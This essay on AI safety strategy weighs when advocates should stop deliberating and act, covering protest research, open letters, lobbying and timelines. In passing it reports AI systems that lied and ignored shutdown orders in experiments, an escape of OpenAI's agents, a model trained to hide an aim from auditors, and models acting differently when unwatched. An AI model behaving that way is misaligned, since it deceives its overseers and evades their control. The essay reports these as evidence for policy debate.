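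Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about what campaigning would do to the field. In September 2023 he sketched two futures. In one, AI safety becomes the community that knows the most about advanced AI systems, attracts the best young researchers, and can supply competent staff when the public demands regulation. In the other, it comes to resemble environmentalism, reaching more people but alienating experts, exaggerating the dangers of existing systems, obstructing useful research, and helping to produce laws full of loopholes. Ngo admitted both were caricatures and said public advocacy could still be valuable.

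Ngo's comment now begins by disclosing a job at OpenAI. Ngo added this within an hour, after another forum member pointed out the conflict of interest. The conflict was relevant because one warning sign in the second scenario was that some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT, OpenAI's product.

Another commenter observed that the argument works just as well with the outcomes swapped. The expert community might make slow progress on technical problems and fail to prevent disaster, or even speed up the race by attracting talent to AI. The mass movement might build a broad coalition, win national laws and international cooperation, and direct vast sums to safety, much as environmentalists did for clean energy. Ngo agreed that the scenarios were meant to prompt intuitions, but replied that the swapped version compared only results, while the original also compared how people in each community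 would think. Ngo believed that clear thinking mattered more for alignment than for renewable energy.

The swap shows that the scenarios aren't evidence of which future is more likely. They do identify a risk that the act-or-wait model leaves out, which is that a campaign can change the people who run it. But a field can also lose credibility by avoiding publicity. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts about two years before Transformer's article, Ngo said that the field had put too much emphasis on fundraising and back-room deals and neglected its public image. Ngo added that outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when those motives lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking.

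### Do radicals help or hurt moderates?

Experiments on other movements have tested Leicht's worry about radicals. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

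Similar evidence comes from a real protest in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil activists repeatedly blocked the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The change was small, and the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests.

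The radicals themselves usually become less popular, and sometimes the cause does too. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found in six experiments that people supported a movement less if it blocked roads or vandalised property. In five of the six, they also supported its central aim less. Violence probably reduces support even more. In May 2016, riots broke out in Barcelona while pollsters were asking Spaniards about 15-M, a protest movement against austerity. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) compared people interviewed before and after the riots, and estimated that the violence had reduced support for the movement by 12 percentage points.

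These results are compatible, because a protest can make its organisers unpopular while drawing attention to an issue and making other groups look moderate. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who worked on the Just Stop Oil study, gives the example of Insulate Britain. Its roadblocks were unpopular, but they made home insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won real policy changes.

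The experiments do not settle Leicht's point about AI safety. Participants in the online studies read descriptions that made it obvious the two groups were separate. AI safety groups often share funders, vocabulary and former colleagues, and no experiment seems to have tested whether the public can tell them apart.

Political polarisation is a slower danger. In 2023 *AI scares and changing public beliefs* warned that much of the American public could become more sceptical of AI risk as the evidence for it grew stronger, as happened with climate change. In Gallup polls analysed by Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap, the share of Republicans who said that global warming had already begun to have effects fell from about half in 2001 to about 30% in 2010, while the share of Democrats rose from about 60% to 70%. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later found that Republican scepticism tended to follow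 news coverage featuring Democratic politicians. This fits Zhang's experiment and suggests that the choice of allies matters more than the amount of publicity. But a quieter climate movement might not have avoided the problem, since a policy that affects a large industry is likely to become partisan eventually.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because a senior member of the group Stop AI had allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He was reportedly carrying a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction, and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's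 public chat group over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack".

This is close to the worst case for visibility. The suspect had no known role in any organisation, but reporters could connect him to one through a few dozen messages. PauseAI's leaders could not have controlled everyone who joined an open chat group, however long they deliberated. They could only decide whether to have one, what language to use in it, and how to respond.

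Some groups have acted quickly to protect their reputations. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman little more than two weeks after making him its director of public engagement. In podcast recordings that had come to light, Sherman called burning down the laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. (Sherman expressed regret for the wording and claimed to have meant that the public would want to shut AI down.)

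Transformer argues that political organising may prevent violence by giving angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect. This conjecture is reasonable, but nobody has tested it for AI. It is also unclear how much the attack damaged the field. Less than four months later, Altman himself told reporters he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. The cause was not yet too discredited to support, although the escape of OpenAI's agents in July may have outweighed the effect of the attack.

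### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

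The employees' letter was highly visible, and its sponsors were unusually credible on the technical questions. It was also carefully limited. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that it did not yet ask any company to slow down. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the choice of "pace" over "pause" and thought the organisers could not have said much more without losing signatures. The letter looks like a success for the modest version of "deliberate first", in which people weigh the risks and then act.

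Soares was glad that the statement existed but criticized its caution. He called it "softpedaling" and objected that phrases such as "develop security measures" made the danger sound like something ordinary methods could handle. According to Altman, OpenAI also helped shape the language, so readers can't treat the letter as purely the independent judgement of its staff.

The letter shows why some goals need publicity, even though visibility can also be a danger. Each company fears that it will fall behind if it slows down alone. A private memo can't solve that problem, because the other companies' staff and the government would not know who had agreed to what. A public letter lets everyone see at once that people in rival companies would welcome a joint arrangement.

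OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed this letter, while no leading laboratory obeyed the pause letter of 2023. The signatories' credibility may have helped, but we can't tell how much from this comparison, because the new letter also asked less of the laboratories, AI had become far more powerful, and OpenAI had disclosed the break-ins a week earlier.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for AI companies to slow down. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

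Amodei also defended the earlier delay, arguing that a slowdown had "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time, and nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. This is a thoughtful argument for waiting, and in making it Amodei identified what had to change. One would also expect this argument from the head of a company that spent those years building AI.

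The reception shows that credibility depends on the audience. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed in public on the same day. Earlier that month, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws had urged the companies to coordinate. President Trump, however, described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". *Hey Dario* (2026), a conservative editorial in the Washington Free Beacon, called Amodei an "effective altruist" and probably the most annoying chief executive in the country.

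People who distrust a messenger sometimes accept the warning and reject only the messenger's plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous and was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so Karpf did not want its chief executive to decide how fast everyone should go.

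Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow progress for customers. As evidence, the subscribers cited the executives' public replies to Amodei and the July letter. They did not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for rules.

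The lawsuit shows a harm from visibility that has little to do with reputation, since the defendants' public statements became evidence against them. But a complaint is only an allegation, and better preparation might not have prevented the lawsuit. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Altman saw no need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often criticizes technology companies, had said there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption. If the executives had waited for legal certainty, they might have waited years. In November, Amodei published principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The plaintiffs had said they did not object to this kind of request.

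### The statement against Anthropic

The people with the most technical knowledge of advanced AI often have the most to gain from it. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, made this point in the survey of experts, saying that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

In November 2026 part of the field made a similar criticism in public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and weakening its safety pledges. It concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and its signatories included Soares, the psychologist Steven Pinker and several Nobel laureates. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a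 safe AI company’*, describes the signatories as people who rarely agree about AI, from safety researchers to those who want AI built as fast as possible.

The statement could have led outsiders to conclude that AI safety people can't agree even about each other, but silence was risky too. If the public sees Anthropic as the main representative of AI safety, people will hold the company's mistakes against the rest of the field. Criticising Anthropic openly is one way to create the separation Leicht thought necessary. The breadth of the coalition also made the statement harder to dismiss as the work of a single faction, though a Nobel laureate in economics is not necessarily an expert on Anthropic's safety practices.

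There is no good evidence yet of what the statement achieved. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that it soon had more than 1,000 signatures, and that Anthropic raised a record $81 billion from its share sale the day after the statement appeared. The statement had little chance of affecting the sale in one day. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.)

### Who decides who is credible?

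A credibility requirement can shut out newcomers, because groups often earn trust by acting. British lawmakers had little reason to trust ControlAI before it briefed them. The Center for AI Safety probably found it easier to collect famous names in 2026 because it had organised the extinction statement in 2023. If only trusted groups may act in public, those trusted now will keep that privilege, including any that don't deserve it.

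A new group may do best to start small. It can brief a few legislators or campaign on a local issue, where a failure would attract little attention, and use the results to show that it is competent. This is another reason to treat visibility and credibility together, since a group with no record needs to be careful about a national campaign but can hold a meeting without anyone's permission.

Established people may also use credibility as an excuse to exclude people unlike them. Transformer cites a 2025 survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical jobs. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI risk, complained that the field leaves out people from poorer countries who will have to live with the results. Rogers told Transformer that some experts are "very rude and dismissive" about involving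 the public. If such experts decide who is credible, they will probably choose people like themselves.

They are the wrong people to ask, because credibility as defined here depends on the audience's trust. A machine learning researcher may be the best person to explain to a national security official how a model escaped its test environment. A parent may do better with a state legislator worried about children and chatbots, if the parent gets the facts right. An organisation that is unsure whom to send can ask the legislator's staff, which takes an afternoon.

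## When should deliberation end?

Asking a legislator's staff whom to send takes an afternoon because the question is narrow. Flynn's advice in 2017 was to wait until the overall strategic picture was clear, which might never happen. Reversibility, visibility and credibility affect how much care an action needs, but they don't set an end date either. Critics can therefore restate their objection in terms of time. If uncertainty justifies another year of study, and some uncertainty remains after that year, the same reasoning justifies the next year too, so nobody ever acts.

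New AI models may raise questions as fast as strategists answer them, so a defender of deliberation can't assume that research will reduce uncertainty and end the wait. Suppose strategists start with ten open questions, and every year they answer five while new models raise five more. A rule against acting until fewer than five questions were open would forbid action permanently, even though the strategists were making excellent progress.

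### Green-Lowe's case for advocacy now

In a series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe argued at length for ending the wait. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group with ten staff. Most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund CAIP, and the series was partly an appeal for money, so he had an obvious interest in the conclusion.

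Green-Lowe went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of people working on AI governance in the United States and sorted them by job title. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or between three and four researchers for every advocate. He left out technical researchers, government employees and his own staff. He kept the list private, so outsiders can't easily check how he classified people. But McAleese's worldwide count also found few people in advocacy groups.

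He thought this ratio was backwards, because governance research does good only through the people who use it. A building crew of 1,000 should have a full-time surveyor, but in a crew of two both people should be putting up walls. The comparison assumes the crew already knows the houses will be safe. If half of them would collapse, it would be worth having a surveyor who could tell which ones, even in a very small crew.

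Much therefore depends on whether advocates already know enough, and Green-Lowe discussed three reasons for waiting. One is doubt about the policies. He replied that the best proposals are modest at their core. A chief executive would have to check with somebody else before releasing a billion-dollar model, such as an insurer, an auditor, a regulator, a lawyer or a safety researcher with whistleblower protection. He put the cost of CAIP's policies at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry. A 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, at $1 million per life, would be worth $1 trillion.

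The 0.1% is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out any chance that the law does harm. An equal chance of causing a billion deaths, perhaps by helping a less careful developer to win the race, would cancel the benefit. Green-Lowe did consider that a law might drive companies abroad, become obsolete, favour a few large firms or lead to the government taking over the industry, but he judged all of these risks unlikely or minor. He added that waiting would not make it easier to write a durable law, because the technology would probably change even faster later.

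Green-Lowe argued that radical uncertainty is appropriate only at the beginning of a field. Gregor Mendel could not sensibly have campaigned for particular biodiversity laws while biologists still disputed what made species different, but nobody now needs more theory before protecting a wetland. He thought AI governance had passed that stage because researchers understood why training can produce goals that developers didn't intend, and AI systems had lied and ignored shutdown orders in experiments. In his view, anyone who still doubted that regulation would help should therefore name a specific drawback.

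This is a good argument that the danger is real, but it is less convincing about the remedy. Ecologists have studied many protected wetlands, whereas as of May 2025 no American state had tried the kind of law Green-Lowe wanted.

People also wait because they feel too inexperienced to persuade politicians. Green-Lowe answered that advocates learn by practising, and that they can no more learn the job by writing journal articles than a paediatrician can. Beginners could work on less controversial bills or in local politics. A delay wouldn't avoid opposition either, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, and at least one would notice an AI safety bill whenever it appeared. Green-Lowe took the danger of partisanship seriously but thought about four hours of training per person would deal with most of it, provided every bill had sponsors from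 both parties.

The last reason for waiting was a shortage of senior people with political experience. Green-Lowe thought money could solve this. Experienced staff with families and mortgages rarely join a group that has funding for only six months, so donors should commit for several years. Recruiters would find candidates for a fee of about 20% of a salary. CAIP had taken a year to hire its ten people because its budget was too uncertain for it to hire more than one or two at a time.

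Finally, he argued that advocates had to start early because laws take so long. Even a bill with massive support in May 2025 might not produce working rules until October 2027, and a campaign that first had to build that support might need until 2030. States can move faster. California's SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months, though the earlier fight over SB 1047 had made that easier.

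### What readers objected to

One reader thought technical research was more promising than lobbying against an industry that would soon be raising hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader added that few people have the talents for both, so moving people between them may gain little. Green-Lowe answered that he had no complaint about technical research and was comparing advocacy only with governance research. But the point about talent also applies to governance researchers. Green-Lowe wanted as many of them as possible to become advocates, yet he also wrote that the best advocates are usually extroverts and that researchers seldom are.

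Another reader doubted that strict rules would leave American AI companies unharmed. The reader said the companies might stay in the United States while new investment went to other countries, and American cloud firms might start offering Chinese models. Green-Lowe replied that avoiding a large risk of catastrophe was worth giving up a little American influence.

Green-Lowe was more cautious about President Biden's executive order. He called it careless to push for an order that only one party supported, especially since he thought it would have reduced the danger only slightly. A reader replied that companies that must report bad test results have a strong reason to improve them. Green-Lowe's criticism is a version of the asymmetric-harm argument, but he wanted to find Republican supporters first, and that step has a clear end.

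Green-Lowe's call to act "now" also allowed for some patience. When a reader suggested drafting legislation, talking to people about it and being ready when Congress wanted to act, he replied that CAIP had mainly been doing this.

### How Muehlhauser and MIRI changed course

Green-Lowe cited Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, as someone who had been cautious for too long. In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote that there was no consensus on how to respond to AI, or even on whether speeding up its development would be good or bad. In 2023 he wrote that "much has changed" and listed twelve policies that he tentatively thought would help, including licences for developers of the most advanced models and safety tests done partly by an independent auditor. Green-Lowe thought that by 2025 such tentative support was too weak.

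The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Muehlhauser had once run, stopped waiting for almost the opposite reason. It had spent many years on the mathematics of alignment. In January 2024 its leaders announced that they no longer expected this research to succeed in time and would now put policy and public communication first. They chose to speak bluntly about extinction because, they argued, other groups already offered a diluted message, audiences notice when somebody is manipulating them, and only the full message could motivate people to accept the drastic measures they wanted.

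Muehlhauser moved towards action because he had found some tentative answers, while MIRI moved because it had given up hope of finding answers soon enough. Both are sensible reasons to stop deliberating. But neither Muehlhauser nor MIRI seems to have said beforehand what would change their minds, which makes it hard to judge whether they moved at the right time. They also moved only after ChatGPT had made politicians more willing to listen.

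### Ball's case for small steps

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who feared locking in a bad dynamic, thought in September 2025 that most proposals for governing AI were still premature. He told Wiblin that superintelligence was 80–90% likely within 20 years, but he thought nobody yet knew enough about the technology's economics. AI companies might come to resemble utilities or Standard Oil, and models that anyone can download might spread power usefully or turn out to be terrible. Early rules could therefore address the wrong problem through the wrong institutions.

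Ball did support "small things now", meaning measures that people would be unlikely to regret however AI developed. One is requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who is ordering it and whether the sequence belongs to a virus. Another is technical work on a model's safeguards, since the methods that stop a chatbot from helping with a bioweapon also help to stop it from encouraging a teenager's suicide. These measures are more concrete than Flynn's exceptions, and a legislature could enact some of them.

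Ball's caution has also given way to new evidence at least once. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 in 2025, partly because he was impressed by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. SB 53 was a milder bill, so we can't tell how much the evidence alone would have moved him.

In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI, which gives him a stake in the question too. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he welcomed state transparency laws and the growth of independent organisations that verify companies' claims, but was alarmed by a voluntary federal programme in which intelligence agencies would test unreleased models against secret standards.

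Ball and Green-Lowe both want outsiders to check companies' work, and disagree mainly about how soon to write detailed rules. CAIP's bill identified dangerous models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Ball expects such thresholds to become outdated and would rather regulate companies than models. Green-Lowe accepted that the thresholds would become outdated and proposed a government office solely to update them. Whether that office could keep up depends on how easily officials can correct a law once it exists.

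Some early laws can help answer the questions that make people hesitate. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and acting too late may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later lawmakers can use. Similarly, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND that treats uncertainty as a reason for the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, for instance on technology for verifying future agreements.

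### How much time is left?

The harm from another year of study depends heavily on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to make a law useless or impossible to pass. Forecasters disagree about this by decades, though they are not all forecasting the same thing.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects very little time before AI surpasses human researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

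The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates for a different milestone. Its panel forecast when most of its members would agree that a commercially available system could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought this 80% likely before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The median date for superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, was 2047.

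Both forecasts could be right, because they concern different milestones. A company might automate its research in 2027 with a system that it never sold and that did accountancy badly. But the AI Futures Project's second forecast covers nearly all tasks, so definitions can't explain the whole gap. Timing explains some of it, because the panel answered in April and May, before the main evidence for the shorter forecast came out. That was METR's estimate in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. There were already signs in May that the panel had been too cautious. Its experts' median forecast was that AI would manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and one model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

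The newer evidence has a weakness too. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

Forecasts also change too often for anyone to base a deadline on the latest one. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *Counterproductive Altruism*, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed, and the sharp revision came less than three months later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. He argues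 that a plan is bad if it assumes nothing decisive will happen that year or if it fails when events take longer.

Suppose a law is worthless if it comes too late, and a period of study has probability *q* of making it too late. The study is then worthwhile only if it multiplies the expected value of a law that arrives in time by more than 1/(1 − *q*). The table applies this condition, with invented probabilities, to one person who expects decisive events very soon and another who expects them in several decades.

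| Length of study | Chance of being too late, short timeline | Improvement needed | Chance of being too late, long timeline | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 10% | 11% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One year | 40% | 67% | 2% | 2% |
| Two years | 70% | 233% | 4% | 4% |

Two people with these views will disagree strongly about a two-year study, but they could easily agree on a three-month one. The calculation applies only to a law that already looks good on balance, because a short timeline is no reason to pass a law that would do harm on average.

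### What a stopping rule needs

Neither side has proposed a rule for ending deliberation, but a reconstruction from their arguments would have four parts:

1. *A named question.* "What is the right strategy for AI?" has no final answer, whereas "Would any Republican on this committee sponsor the bill?" does.
2. *A date.* When it arrives, the group decides with whatever it knows. Since forecasts keep moving, this should be a date on the calendar and not "two years before superintelligence".
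3. *A result that would change the decision.* If a group would support a bill whatever the research found, the research can't improve that decision and there is no reason to wait for it.
4. *An estimate of the cost of delay.* Even a rough number is better than assuming that the cost is zero.

The group should write all this down before it starts deliberating. Otherwise, its members can always find one more question to answer when the deadline arrives. They may still extend the deadline, but they should have to name a new question and reassess the downsides of waiting.

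### Outside testing as an example

Suppose that in December 2026 an advocacy group has to decide whether to support a federal law that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to let independent testers examine each model before release.

People have good reasons to hesitate. Taylor (2026), who set up the American government's testing centre, warns in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI systems is not growing as fast as their capabilities. Krywko similarly reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If the tests are poor, requiring models to pass them could reassure the public about a dangerous model.

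The group could make this worry testable by asking whether independent testers can find serious faults that a developer has hidden on purpose. Researchers at Anthropic tried something like this in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, without access to its internal workings or training data.

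For a larger trial, three developers could each hide ten faults in a copy of a model and give testers the access the law would guarantee. The group might set a deadline of 31 March 2027, about three months into the new Congress. It could agree to support the law if the testers found at least 20 of the 30 faults. If they found 10 to 19, it would support a testing law that expires after two years. If they found fewer than 10, it would support only a duty to give outsiders access and publish their findings, with no official pass.

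Staying out of the drafting for those three months could reduce the group's influence, and if the law came later as a result, models released untested in the meantime could cause harm. If the group put the chance of missing its opportunity at 10%, waiting would be justified only if the trial made its eventual decision at least 11% more valuable. That seems plausible, because the results could change which law the group supported. If Congress were going to vote in February, the group would have to decide without the trial.

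Even if testers score well in the trial at finding what a developer has hidden, they might still miss what a model is hiding. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people can no longer observe how they behave when they think nobody is watching. If the researcher is right, this problem will get worse with each generation, so waiting several years for better tests could be a mistake. The problem is also a reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety.

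We can find out whether two informed people would reach the same verdict before anyone knows how the law turns out by asking them in advance what each possible result would mean. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a small pilot on AI progress, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters to make predictions based on hypothetical test results. Advocates could do the same with the trial by writing down which law they would support if the testers found five, 15 or 25 faults.

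Judging by their published views, Green-Lowe and Ball might well agree about a high score if the testers were independent and published their results, but they would probably disagree about a low one. Green-Lowe might still think that any second opinion was better than none, while Ball might object that the rule was ineffective and would be hard to remove. If intelligence agencies did the testing in secret, Ball might oppose the law even if the agencies found all 30 faults. In that case the trial couldn't settle their disagreement, and they would do better to spend the three months debating who should do the testing.
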